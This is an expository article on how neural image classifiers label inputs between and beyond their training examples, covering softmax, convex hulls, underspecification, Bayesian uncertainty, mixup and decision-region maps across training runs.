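# How neural classifiers behave between and beyond their training examples, and what this shows about their internal representations

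## Classifiers, decision regions and what counts as off-distribution

A neural classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and gives a score to each of a fixed set of classes. Engineers train it by adjusting the network's internal numbers until the right class tends to score highest on a large set of labelled examples. It can be very accurate on new inputs that resemble its training examples, but on other inputs it may switch labels for no visible reason, or label a picture that shows nothing recognizable with near-total confidence. Researchers disagree about why. Some think these outputs are a sign that the network has no orderly, reusable representation of its categories. Others attribute them to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, or to how little any training set determines about the network's behaviour on other inputs. Part of the disagreement arises because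 people have different inputs in mind, so the terms need careful definition.

### From pixels to a label

A greyscale image in the format of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is 28 pixels wide and 28 high. It can be written as a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel, so every such image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. A neural classifier passes this list through a stack of layers. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes the most basic kind of layer, which multiplies the incoming numbers by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common such function, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

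The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. A formula called softmax then turns the logits z₁ to zₖ into positive numbers that sum to one:

confidence in class j = exp(zⱼ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ)]

People usually read these numbers as the network's confidence. The label is simply the class with the highest one.

An input's representation is the pattern of activity it produces in the hidden layers. The word also refers to how these patterns are organised across many inputs. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes there, often as a direction in a hidden layer. The features a network learns depend on the distinctions in its training task. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it dogs. The task had not required the network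 to separate cats from dogs, and the two largely overlapped in the layer just before the output. A standard test that uses distance in that layer to detect unfamiliar inputs scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, define the decision region of a class as the set of all inputs that receive its label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score. Together the regions fill the whole input space. With 256 shades of grey, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of MNIST's size. Nearly all of them look like static, and the classifier labels every one. The training set contains tens of thousands of images. A region can have several separate pieces. In a small three-class example that Ballester and colleagues draw, one region has two pieces and a hole, while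 the other two have odd bulges around outliers in the training data.

The layers of a ReLU network divide the input space into many-sided cells, as Freeborn explains, and within each cell every logit is a linear function of the pixels. The points where two linear functions are equal generally form a flat surface, so the decision boundary is made up of flat pieces.

Liu and Hansen (2025), in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, point out that any function that assigns more than one label across a connected space must jump somewhere, even though the logits change continuously. A sudden change of label between two similar images is therefore not a fault in itself, although the jumps can occur in odd places.

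### No way to answer "none of these"

Softmax confidences sum to one whatever the input. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) describes this as a closed-world assumption that every input belongs to one of the known classes. A cat-and-dog classifier given a photograph of an aeroplane therefore divides all its confidence between cat and dog.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, not on whether the logits are high or low overall. Suppose a photograph of a cat produces a logit of 6 for cat and 2 for dog. Softmax gives cat a probability of 98%. If a photograph of an aeroplane produces logits of −6 for cat and −10 for dog, softmax still gives cat 98%, even though both scores are low.

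Even a fifty-fifty split would not mean "neither", because it is also the right output for a blurred photograph that certainly shows one animal or the other. Li and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about which label is right from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. They found that a classifier can be uncertain about ordinary inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. ImageNet photographs with several objects in them got high uncertainty, although they were ordinary members of the collection, while unfamiliar pictures of striped textures got about as little uncertainty as familiar photographs.

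In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) observed that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get low confidence for every class. In one of their examples, a network labelled a photograph of rocks as a baseball. They replaced softmax with a layer that uses the distance between an input's scores and those typical of each known class to estimate the probability that the input belongs to an unknown class.

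The more obvious fix is to add a class for "anything else" and train on examples of it. Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as the examples of anything else. The classifier assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the extra class, but it failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. For this approach to work, a designer would have to collect examples in advance that resemble whatever unexpected inputs the classifier later receives.

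The output layer and the training task force the network to choose among its labels, and would do so even if the hidden layers were perfectly organised. A confident label on an aeroplane shows that the network had no other kind of answer available, but we need further evidence to tell how it represents cats.

### Three kinds of off-distribution input

An input is off-distribution when the process that produced the training data would be very unlikely to produce anything like it. The term covers at least three situations that people often confuse, which differ in where the input lies and whether it has a correct label.

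Mixtures lie between training examples. The simplest is a pixel-by-pixel weighted average of two images. Engineers sometimes train networks on such averages, with labels mixed in the same proportions, a technique called mixup. Guo and Mao (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, describe it as a constraint on the network's behaviour away from natural data. They also found that a mixture can land on or near a real example of some class, whose label then conflicts with the blended one. Such conflicts may be uncommon. *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) measured how close mixtures came to other classes in a network's hidden layer, and suggests that most fall in empty space, because real data occupy only a tiny part of the layer's space. An image in that empty space has no clearly correct label, and there are arguments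 for "both", "neither" and an even split.

When a natural example is changed only slightly, the right answer is still clear. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier's label changes while people still see the original class. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that one could change a network's prediction at will by making imperceptible changes to test images. The usual illustration is an altered photograph of a panda that still looks exactly like a panda but no longer gets that label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) said such results suggest that accurate classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts", and noted that much simpler linear classifiers have the same weakness. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*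 (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proved that, under mild assumptions, even image networks with purely random weights, which have learned nothing, have adversarial examples very close to a given input.

The standard countermeasure is adversarial training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines this as repeatedly generating adversarial examples during training and adding them to the training data with their correct labels. The network becomes harder to fool but usually loses some accuracy on unaltered inputs, and the repeated generation makes training take a lot of computation.

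Other inputs are far from all the data, such as pure static, or a handwritten digit given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Usually none of the available classes is correct for these inputs. The network still assigns one, because the outermost cells of its input space extend without limit. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes how whatever rule applied at the edge of the data continues to apply farther out.

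Li and colleagues distinguish two ways an input can be far from the training data. In covariate shift, the input's appearance changes but its class does not, while in semantic shift the class itself is new. A cartoon of a cat is a covariate shift, and a classifier can still label it correctly. The aeroplane image is a semantic shift for the cat-and-dog network, even though it is a natural photograph.

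### What "between" means in high dimensions

A classifier seems to interpolate between its training examples and become unreliable when it has to extrapolate. Researchers usually count an input as interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training examples, and as extrapolation if it lies outside. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and sum to one. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

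By that definition, almost nothing is interpolation. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. With fewer than about 2^(d/2)/d points, the probability that a new point falls inside their convex hull goes to zero as d grows. For 784 dimensions, that threshold is roughly 10¹¹⁵ points. Images aren't spread uniformly through a ball, so they also tested real image datasets, using either a central patch or a shrunken copy of each image. The share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially with the number of pixels, and was negligible by 147 pixels, which is 19% of an MNIST image and less than 1% of an ImageNet image.

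A point lies outside the hull whenever some flat cut separates it from every training example. With hundreds of dimensions, there are so many directions to cut in that a new image nearly always lies beyond all the training examples in at least one of them. Another reason new images fall outside the hull is that volume in high dimensions gathers near the surface, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes. In a 784-dimensional ball, more than 99.9% of the volume lies in the outermost 1% of the radius, which leaves little interior for a new image to fall in.

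Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every full-size test image in MNIST and in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, lies outside the convex hull of its training set. Networks label most of these images correctly, so being outside the hull does not explain erratic outputs.

Averaging the pixels of a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 7 from the training set produces an image of both digits overlaid. The image is black where the strokes overlap, perhaps along the top, and half-grey where only one passes. No pen would produce it, but it lies inside the convex hull of the training images because it is halfway between two of them. A 3 from a new writer lies outside the hull, so the hull test counts this ordinary digit as extrapolation and the overlaid image as interpolation.

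Plain pixel distance does no better. In Yousefzadeh's measurements, the farthest CIFAR-10 test photograph lies about 3,500 units from the hull, and so at least that far from every training image. Two training images are 4,838 units apart on average, so the double exposure midway between a typical pair is about 2,400 units from each. By this measure, the double exposure is closer to the training data than that genuine photograph. Yousefzadeh warns that such distances can mislead, because moving a cat across the frame or changing the background moves an image far in pixel space without changing its subject.

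People usually judge whether an input is off-distribution by its closeness to the data manifold, the thin, curved part of input space near which natural examples lie. Handwritten digits vary in slant, thickness, size and a few other ways, far fewer than the 784 pixels in each image. A path along the manifold from an upright 3 to a slanted 3 passes through a slightly slanted 3, whereas the pixel average of the two is a smudge. The manifold may contain nothing between a 3 and a 7. So the average of two photographs can be much further from natural images than a new photograph is, regardless of which of them lies in the convex hull of the training examples.

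Balestriero and colleagues also tested whether images fall inside the hull in the hidden layer of a network trained on ImageNet. When they kept ten randomly chosen dimensions of the layer's 512, at least 90% of test images fell inside. With thirty dimensions, the share was 14% for MNIST and 1% or less for CIFAR and ImageNet. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the activity in such a layer lies on a curved sheet that should be flattened first. For example, the hull of two points on an arc is the straight chord between them, so any new point between them on the arc falls outside the hull. He trained a second network to compress the activity of 128 hidden units and found that eight coordinates, sometimes four, were enough to keep the original accuracy. In those coordinates, the vast majority of test images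 lay inside the hull.

The two results are compatible, and Freeborn concludes that most predictions are probably extrapolation when judged by the hull and close to interpolation when judged along the manifold. But with tens of thousands of training points, almost any point will fall inside the hull in four dimensions and almost none will in a hundred, so the result of the hull test depends mostly on the number of dimensions used. Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better than hull membership did.

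Classifiers often give odd outputs on double exposures, on subtly altered photographs and on things unlike anything in their training data. These outputs may mean that the classifiers represent the categories poorly. But a network with good representations might also produce them, either because of the geometry of the space or because training did not determine what the output should be for such inputs.

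## Why training data leave the outputs between examples open

Suppose a training set has only two examples, x = −1 with label −1 and x = +1 with label +1, and a classifier takes its label from the sign of its output. The function f(x) = x fits both examples exactly. So does g(x) = x − 3 sin(πx), because the sine term is zero at both points. But at x = 0.5, f gives 0.5 and g gives −2.5, so they assign opposite labels, and the training set doesn't determine which label is right. Adding any other function that is zero at −1 and +1 to f gives another exact fit.

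Training data also leave an image classifier's outputs between examples open, though there are tens of thousands of examples and each image has hundreds of dimensions. A held-out test set rules out functions only by their outputs at the test inputs. One test example at x = 0.5 would distinguish the line from the wavy function, but test images come from the same source as the training images, which doesn't produce images of a 3 superimposed on a 7.

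D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data but may behave differently elsewhere. Misleading training data cause a different problem. In one case, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Any network that scored as well as possible on those photographs would have used the ink. When a procedure is underspecified, by contrast, one of the candidate networks may behave well everywhere, but its held-out score doesn't distinguish it from the others. The architecture, the optimiser and the random initial weights determine which network training returns.

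### How gradient descent fills the gaps

Gradient descent changes each weight in small steps, in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples. Each step also changes the output at every other input. Domingos (2020) derived the size of this change in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*.

In each step, a weight moves in proportion to a sum over the training examples. Each example contributes its current error multiplied by how sensitive the output there is to that weight. The output at a new input x then changes by the weight's movement multiplied by the sensitivity at x. Adding this up over all the weights gives

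rate of change of f(x) = −(1/N) Σₙ K(x, xₙ) eₙ

where N is the number of training examples and eₙ is the slope of the loss at example n (for squared error, twice the difference between output and label). K measures the similarity of the gradients at two inputs:

K(x, x′) = Σⱼ [∂f(x)/∂wⱼ] · [∂f(x′)/∂wⱼ]

It is large when the same weights push the output in the same direction at both inputs. Adding up the changes over the whole of training gives

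final f(x) = initial f(x) − (1/N) Σₙ ∫ K(x, xₙ) eₙ dt

The network's prediction at a new point is its output there before training, plus corrections from the training errors. Each correction is weighted by how similar the network's gradient at that training example is to its gradient at the new point.

A model with two weights, f(x) = a·x + b·sin(πx), can learn either of the functions above, depending on its initial weights. At x = −1 and x = +1 the sine is zero, so b doesn't affect the training error and stays at its initial value, while a moves to 1. If b starts at 0, training ends with the straight line, whose output at x = 0.5 is 0.5. If b starts at −3 and a at 0, training raises the output at x = 0.5 from −3 to only −2.5, so the label there depends on the random initial value of b.

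Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, produced the same effect in a ReLU network with six hidden units, trained to fit y = 2x + 1 on inputs from 0 to 1.98. One unit was active only for inputs above 2, so it received no training signal, and its untrained weights affected the output for all of those inputs. The test error stayed higher than in a network whose units were all active somewhere in the training range.

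Domingos argued from the formula that deep networks are approximately kernel machines, memorising their training data and matching new inputs against them. A kernel machine is an older kind of model that measures how similar a new input is to each stored training example and takes a weighted sum of the similarities. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) describes a classic version in which similarity fades with distance, so the closest examples determine the answer. Domingos's argument would explain why deep networks become unreliable away from their training examples, and it casts doubt on the common view that they discover new representations.

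The formula does not support so strong a conclusion, because its derivation needs only the chain rule. It therefore holds for any differentiable model trained in this way, including one with perfectly organised representations. Domingos also notes that the coefficients depend on the new input, unlike those of an ordinary kernel machine. The similarity measure also changes during training, and the result looks a lot like a learned representation. Guo and colleagues compared gradients for ten images per class from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that similarities were mixed across classes before training but became high within each class and near zero between classes afterwards.

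The original theorem also assumes infinitely small training steps. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) shows that this assumption causes significant errors at realistic step sizes, and derives an exact version for classifiers. On a small three-class problem, the similarity values from the exact version did not track ordinary distance, and in most directions they increased farther from the data. This is hard to reconcile with attributing unreliability to similarity that fades with distance.

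Guo and colleagues used gradient similarity to study unfamiliar inputs. They trained a network on the handwritten MNIST digits 0 to 4 and drew a two-dimensional map of the gradients. The trained digits formed separate clusters, but 5 to 9 did not, even though a 7 looks like a 1. They also tested a network trained on all ten handwritten digits on printed ones. It recognised 0 to 5 and 8 fairly well but 6, 7 and 9 poorly, and accuracy tended to be higher for digits with higher similarity to the training digits. The letters M, N, U, V and A had low similarity to every MNIST digit and showed no class structure.

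They conclude that the network mostly memorises and interpolates. Its poor recognition of printed digits supports this, since a printed 6 is still a 6. The letters are weaker evidence, because an M isn't a digit and should have low similarity to all ten. Training on 0 to 4 also didn't require the network to separate a 5 from an 8.

### What the designer's assumptions add

A network's designer can settle some of the outputs that the data leave open by choosing how to represent the input. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a network with five hidden layers to reproduce sin(x) from values of x between −π and π, then tested it between π and 3π. Inside the training range, its average error was 0.3% of the target's average size. Outside the range, the error was 155.9%, whereas always answering zero would have given an error of 100%. They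 then gave an otherwise identical network sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs instead of x, and its error was 0.3% both inside and outside the range.

The new inputs work because every x beyond π has the same sine and cosine as some x in the training range, which turns extrapolation into interpolation. One of the inputs is also sin(x), the answer itself. By choosing these inputs, the researchers built in the assumption that the function repeats, so the network did not discover it. That assumption could have been wrong. A certain ninth-degree polynomial stays within about 1% of sin(x) over the training range and then diverges sharply from it. If that polynomial had been the true function, the same predictions would have been off by 99.8%.

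Aguilar and colleagues also prove a limit on what data from inside the range can reveal. Suppose two candidate functions differ there by ε (the root-mean-square difference), and each of n training labels carries random noise with standard deviation σ. For any test that tries to tell from these data which candidate produced them, there is at least one candidate for which its chance of being right is no more than

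Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 examples, ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, this is 52%, barely better than a coin toss. With a million examples it is almost 100%, so the theorem rules out nothing. The claim that no in-distribution test can separate the candidates therefore holds only when noise swamps the difference between them. If the candidates agree exactly throughout the range, the limit is 50% however much data there is.

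As the paper acknowledges, the limit places no restriction on the sin(x) experiment, which had no noise. But even where the data could in principle settle the choice between sets of input features, a standard method often chose the wrong one. Aguilar and colleagues ran 300 trials on sin(x) using cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data. It picked the sine and cosine features in 81% of trials and polynomials in the rest. Scoring the candidates on a strip just outside the training range gave the correct choice every time.

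Good features weren't always enough for accurate extrapolation, because a model's architecture also affected its predictions beyond the training data. For planets orbiting other stars, Kepler's third law is linear in the logarithms of orbit size, stellar mass and orbital period. Linear regression on these logarithms, trained on planets in small orbits and tested on larger ones, had an error of 3.8%. A neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 60.9%, compared with 79.0% on the raw numbers.

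### Uncertainty between clusters of data

A model's uncertainty should be high at inputs where the training data leave the output open. Bayesian neural networks are meant to achieve this by keeping a probability distribution over the weights instead of one setting, so their predictions spread out wherever plausible weight settings give different outputs. In the two-example problem, the spread should be small at −1 and +1, where the line and the wavy function have the same values, and large at 0.5.

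Computing this distribution exactly is infeasible for all but very small networks, so engineers approximate it. The mean-field method treats every weight as an independent random quantity. Monte Carlo dropout switches off hidden units at random and measures how much the output varies. In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) trained a mean-field network on two separate clusters of points from a sine wave. The network was about as confident in the gap between the clusters as at the data. A much slower reference method, applied to the same kind of network, gave greater uncertainty in the gap.

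Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved why this happens in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If the output weights wᵢ are independent and the first-layer weights are fixed, the variance of the output is

Var f(x) = Σᵢ Var(wᵢ) · hᵢ(x)² + Var(b)

where hᵢ(x) is the activity of hidden unit i and b is a constant term. Along any line through the input space, a ReLU unit's activity is zero on one side of a threshold and rises in a straight line on the other. Its square only ever curves upwards, and so does a sum of such squares. A curve like that cannot have a hump between two low points. The result covers the usual form of dropout. When the first-layer weights are random too, as in the full mean-field method, a looser limit applies along certain lines.

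The independence of the weights causes the problem. A network can fit both clusters and still vary freely between them only if changes in some weights offset changes in others. Independent weights cannot offset each other in this way, so any variation in the gap also worsens the fit at the data.

The same paper proves that networks with two or more hidden layers can escape the limit in principle. In practice, both approximations were often about ten times too confident between clusters, and extra layers did not help. Even when one network started from weights that gave the right uncertainty, further training removed it, which suggests that the training objective is part of the cause. *Liberty or Depth* (2020) disputes the pessimism about deep networks and shows a three-layer mean-field network with clearly raised uncertainty in the gap. But *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference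 in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that this uncertainty was still lower than the reference method's. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) also reports a method that gives high uncertainty between clusters.

When a method fails to capture uncertainty, using its uncertainty estimates to choose training points can work worse than choosing them at random. Foong, Burt and colleagues tested the methods on 11,934 measurements from a naval propulsion dataset. They started each method with five labelled points, then 50 times added a label where its predictions were most uncertain. The reference method's error was 0.04 with points chosen this way and 0.12 with points chosen at random. For the one-hidden-layer mean-field network, the errors were 0.94 and 0.15, on a scale where always predicting the average scores about 1. The points chosen using this network's uncertainty had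 missed whole clusters of data lying between the others.

These were regression problems with few input variables, and Foong and colleagues say the results matter most there. In an image space of hundreds of dimensions, few examples lie between others in the same sense. Still, the same network on the same data was overconfident under one method of calculation and suitably uncertain under another. A network's confidence in the gaps between examples can therefore come from the approximation used to calculate it rather than from how the network represents its inputs.

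### Disagreement between training runs

A cruder way to find what the data leave open is to train several networks that differ only in their random seed and compare their outputs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, on ImageNet, and all had accuracies close to 75.9%. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, two copies gave different labels to 51% of the photographs on average. On ImageNet's own test photographs, they differed on 16%, or about 25% for the classes that also appear in ObjectNet. Larger networks with more pretraining differed less often, but the rate still rose from 9% on ImageNet to 25% on ObjectNet.

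Part of the rise comes from mistakes. The ResNet-50 copies classified only 26% of ObjectNet images correctly, and two networks that are both wrong about an image can give many different wrong answers. The random seed also affected how accurately the networks classified damaged images. Accuracy varied about 20 times as much between copies on heavily pixelated photographs as on clean ones, and a copy's accuracy on clean photographs did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

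Disagreement between the copies is therefore a useful sign that the training data have not determined the output. Agreement is weaker evidence that they have, because the copies share an architecture and an optimiser and can produce the same output without support from the data. Aguilar and colleagues ran their sin(x) network with three seeds, and the error outside the training range was close to 156% each time, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

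They also trained a network to detect tumours in tissue images from three hospitals. On a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it reached 0.998 on images from those hospitals. On images from another hospital it averaged 0.754, and the score varied widely between random seeds. Converting all the images to a common stain colour raised that average to 0.984 and cut the variation between seeds about sixtyfold. The original training data had left open how the network should respond to unfamiliar stain colours, which it no longer encountered after the conversion.

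### Specifying the missing outputs with mixup

Designers can also supply the missing outputs as training targets, and mixup does this with its blended images and labels. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, defined each blend as

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ  and  ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. In the two-example problem, giving weight 0.75 to +1 and 0.25 to −1 produces an input of 0.5 with a label of 0.5. The straight line fits this and every other blend, while the wavy function is 3 units off. Mixup thus builds in the assumption that outputs should change linearly between examples.

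The researchers tested CIFAR-10 networks on blends of random pairs of training images and counted a miss whenever the predicted class belonged to neither image. The mixup network had fewer misses than an ordinary one, and its outputs changed less steeply. Mixup also reduced test error on ordinary photographs, from 5.6% to 4.2% for one CIFAR-10 network and from 23.6% to 22.1% for a ResNet-50 in a long training run on ImageNet. Blending only images of the same class did not bring these gains. Mixup made wrong labels harder to memorise too. After the researchers replaced half of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, the final test error was 44.6% with ordinary training and 12.7% with mixup.

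The blended targets can conflict with the original ones. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a quarter of the labels are positive at x = −1 and three quarters at x = +1. A simple S-shaped model can match both proportions exactly, but it cannot also follow the straight line between them, where mixup's blended targets lie. The best fit to all the targets has a gentler slope, so the model no longer matches the proportions at the examples. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) shows that a sufficiently flexible classifier usually avoids this conflict, though not on every dataset. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) warns against training for too long.

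Mixup's success shows that an ordinary architecture can give orderly outputs between examples once it is trained on targets there. At least some of the erratic outputs therefore come from missing targets rather than from a limit on what the network can compute. Mixup's success is much weaker evidence about representations, because once blends are part of the training data, good outputs on them show mainly that the training worked. A network could learn to judge how strongly each of two overlaid photographs shows through without encoding wheels or ears as reusable parts. The lower error on ordinary photographs may mean that mixup improved the network's features, but it could also come from a smoother final mapping from much the same features to the labels.

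## What classifiers output on the planes between training images

Blends of two images, like those in mixup, lie on a straight line. Three images span a plane, and the labels a network gives across that plane can be drawn as a map. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) drew such maps for networks trained on CIFAR-10. They wanted to know whether two training runs fill in the space between examples the same way, and how the result depends on the network's size.

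### Mapping a plane through three images

The method starts with three randomly chosen training images, x₁, x₂ and x₃. Let v be x₂ − x₁, and let w be the part of x₃ − x₁ that is at right angles to v. Every point on the plane is then an image of the form

x₁ + a·v + b·w

The first image is at a = 0, b = 0, the second is at a = 1, b = 0, and the third has b = 1. The researchers lay a grid of 2,500 points over the plane, extending a little beyond the three images. They input each point to the network as an image and colour the point by the label the network assigns.

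Points inside the triangle between the three images are weighted averages of them, like the overlaid 3 and 7. The triangle covers at most about 35% of the rectangular grid. Everywhere else, at least one image has a negative weight, so the picture includes a faint photographic negative of that image.

Somepalli and colleagues used planes through real images because planes through random points show almost nothing. They prove a lemma about this. Suppose an image has n pixel values between 0 and 1, and a network's output f, also between 0 and 1, changes gradually:

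|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ (L/√n) · ‖x − y‖

A small L means that the output changes slowly everywhere. If every pixel value is random, the output lies within t of its median value with probability at least

1 − L · exp(−2πnt²/L²) / (πt√n)

For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values, the probability is more than 99.98% when L = 5 and t = 0.1. It is this high because, in so many dimensions, nearly every random image is close to some image on the other side of the median.

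The lemma guarantees little for steeper networks. If changing every pixel value by 3% can swing the output from near 0 to near 1, L is at least 33, and the formula guarantees nothing at t = 0.1. Adversarial examples suggest that ordinary networks are often this steep in places. The measured labels were still very uniform. On planes through random-pixel images, the convolutional network DenseNet labeled every point "bird", and a vision transformer output "frog" or "automobile". So a classifier's labels hardly vary over most of the input space, and the complicated maps come from the small part near real images.

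### Agreement between architectures and between runs

To compare two networks, Somepalli and colleagues calculate the share of grid points where both give the same label, and average it over 500 planes:

R(A, B) = average over planes of [points where A and B agree / all grid points]

They call this the reproducibility score.

The maps differed between architectures. On a plane through images of an aeroplane, a frog and a bird, convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, all produced similar regions. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which cut the image into patches, also had an "automobile" region, although none of the three images showed a car. A fully connected network, in which every unit receives every pixel, had a much more broken-up map.

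Repeated runs of one architecture agreed more closely. A supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* compares agreement on the planes with agreement on test photographs, both unaltered and after changes such as rotation, cropping, blurring and colour shifts:

| Network | Test photographs | Altered photographs | Planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-30 | 96.2% | 84.8% | 86.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 83.7% |
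| Vision transformer | 86.9% | 78.4% | 75.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.6% | 69.9% | 66.5% |

Two runs of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, disagreed on 4% of test photographs, 16% of points on the planes and 16% of the altered photographs. The planes therefore produced no more disagreement than fairly ordinary distortions of photographs. Runs of the very wide WideResNet-30 agreed most often on the planes, but still differed at 13% of points. The two patch-based networks were small versions with test accuracies of 75% and 82%, against 95% for ResNet-18, so some of their disagreement may come from poor training rather than from their architecture.

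The optimiser also affected agreement. ResNet-18's agreement was 79.8% with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, and 83.7% with plain stochastic gradient descent. It rose to 87.2% with an added method that favours weights that can change slightly with little effect on training error. Distillation, which trains a student network on a teacher network's outputs, made the student's map more like the teacher's than ordinary training did in almost every pairing. These results fit the idea that the training procedure determines outputs that the data leave unspecified.

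Mixup changed the maps less than one might expect. A ResNet-18 trained with mixup agreed with an ordinary one at 77.4% of points, compared with 83.7% for two ordinary runs. This is possibly because mixup mainly changes how confident the network is between images, while the maps show only the top label.

### Double descent and fragmentation

As a neural network grows, its test error often falls, rises, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network can just fit its training data. Classical statistics predicts only the first fall and the rise, because a model with too few parameters misses the pattern in the data and one with too many also fits the noise.

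Somepalli and colleagues reproduced double descent by varying the width k of ResNet-18, meaning the number of filters in its layers. The standard network has k = 64. They trained each network for 4,000 passes through the data, once with the correct labels and once with 20% of the labels replaced by random wrong ones. With the wrong labels, test error reached a low at k = 4, peaked at k = 10, and then kept falling as k increased. With the correct labels, test error had no pronounced peak.

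Wrong labels make the peak larger because a network needs extra capacity to fit them. At k = 4, the network had not learned the wrong labels, which partly explains its low test error. At k = 10, it fitted most of the correctly labelled images but only some of the mislabelled ones. The peak therefore came slightly before the network could fit all the training labels, whereas in simple models it comes when training error reaches zero.

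The researchers then counted the separate regions on each plane. If a plane has two unconnected patches of "frog" and one of "ship", the count is three. The fragmentation score is the average count over 1,000 planes. The count depends on where the plane cuts, since two patches that look separate may join outside the plane, just as a flat cut through the fingers of a hand shows separate discs even though the fingers join at the palm.

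With wrong labels, fragmentation peaked sharply near the interpolation threshold. In one example at k = 10, the network labeled the three images correctly, but the map around them broke into many small pieces. By k = 20 there were fewer pieces, and at k = 64 the boundaries were smooth. Even with correct labels, fragmentation had a smaller peak around k = 7. Agreement between runs also dropped near the threshold, whether the runs differed in their initial weights or in the sampling of the training data, so the small regions were mostly different in each run.

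Wrong labels could cause the peak in test error in two ways. A network that fits a mislabelled image has to put a small island of the wrong class around it, and some test images might fall on these islands. Or the boundaries might become unstable and create regions that the data do not require. Somepalli and colleagues favour instability. Their best evidence is that wide networks fit almost all the wrong labels with fewer regions, so the extra regions at k = 10 cannot have been necessary.

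They also measured the distance from each image to the edge of its region in random directions. Beyond k = 10 this distance increased, even for mislabelled images, so the islands seemed to grow while test error fell. This is weaker evidence, because the distance in a random direction may not reflect how many natural images an island contains.

If the peak comes from differences between runs, averaging many runs should remove it. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) tested this with small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, again with 20% label noise. Individual networks had the usual peak in error, but averaging the confidences of 32 or more independently trained networks removed it.

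They also trained networks on completely random labels, where there is nothing to learn. The best strategy is then to give each of the ten classes 10% confidence, which has a test loss of 2.30. Near the threshold, individual networks averaged a loss of 8.66 because they were confident in arbitrary classes. An ensemble that approximated a Bayesian neural network had a loss of 2.30. Averaging 16 ordinary networks reduced the peak in loss but did not remove it.

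Cheng and Spiegel's results support the instability explanation, although they did not count regions. Errors that cancel out in an average must differ between networks, so they come largely from chance in each training run and are poor evidence about how the architecture represents frogs or ships.

### Changes during training

Double descent can also happen while a single network trains, with test error falling, rising and falling again. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) found that the effect was larger when more labels were wrong, and did not detect it in test error when all the labels were correct. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) also used wrong labels to study it, in ResNet-18 networks trained for 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10.

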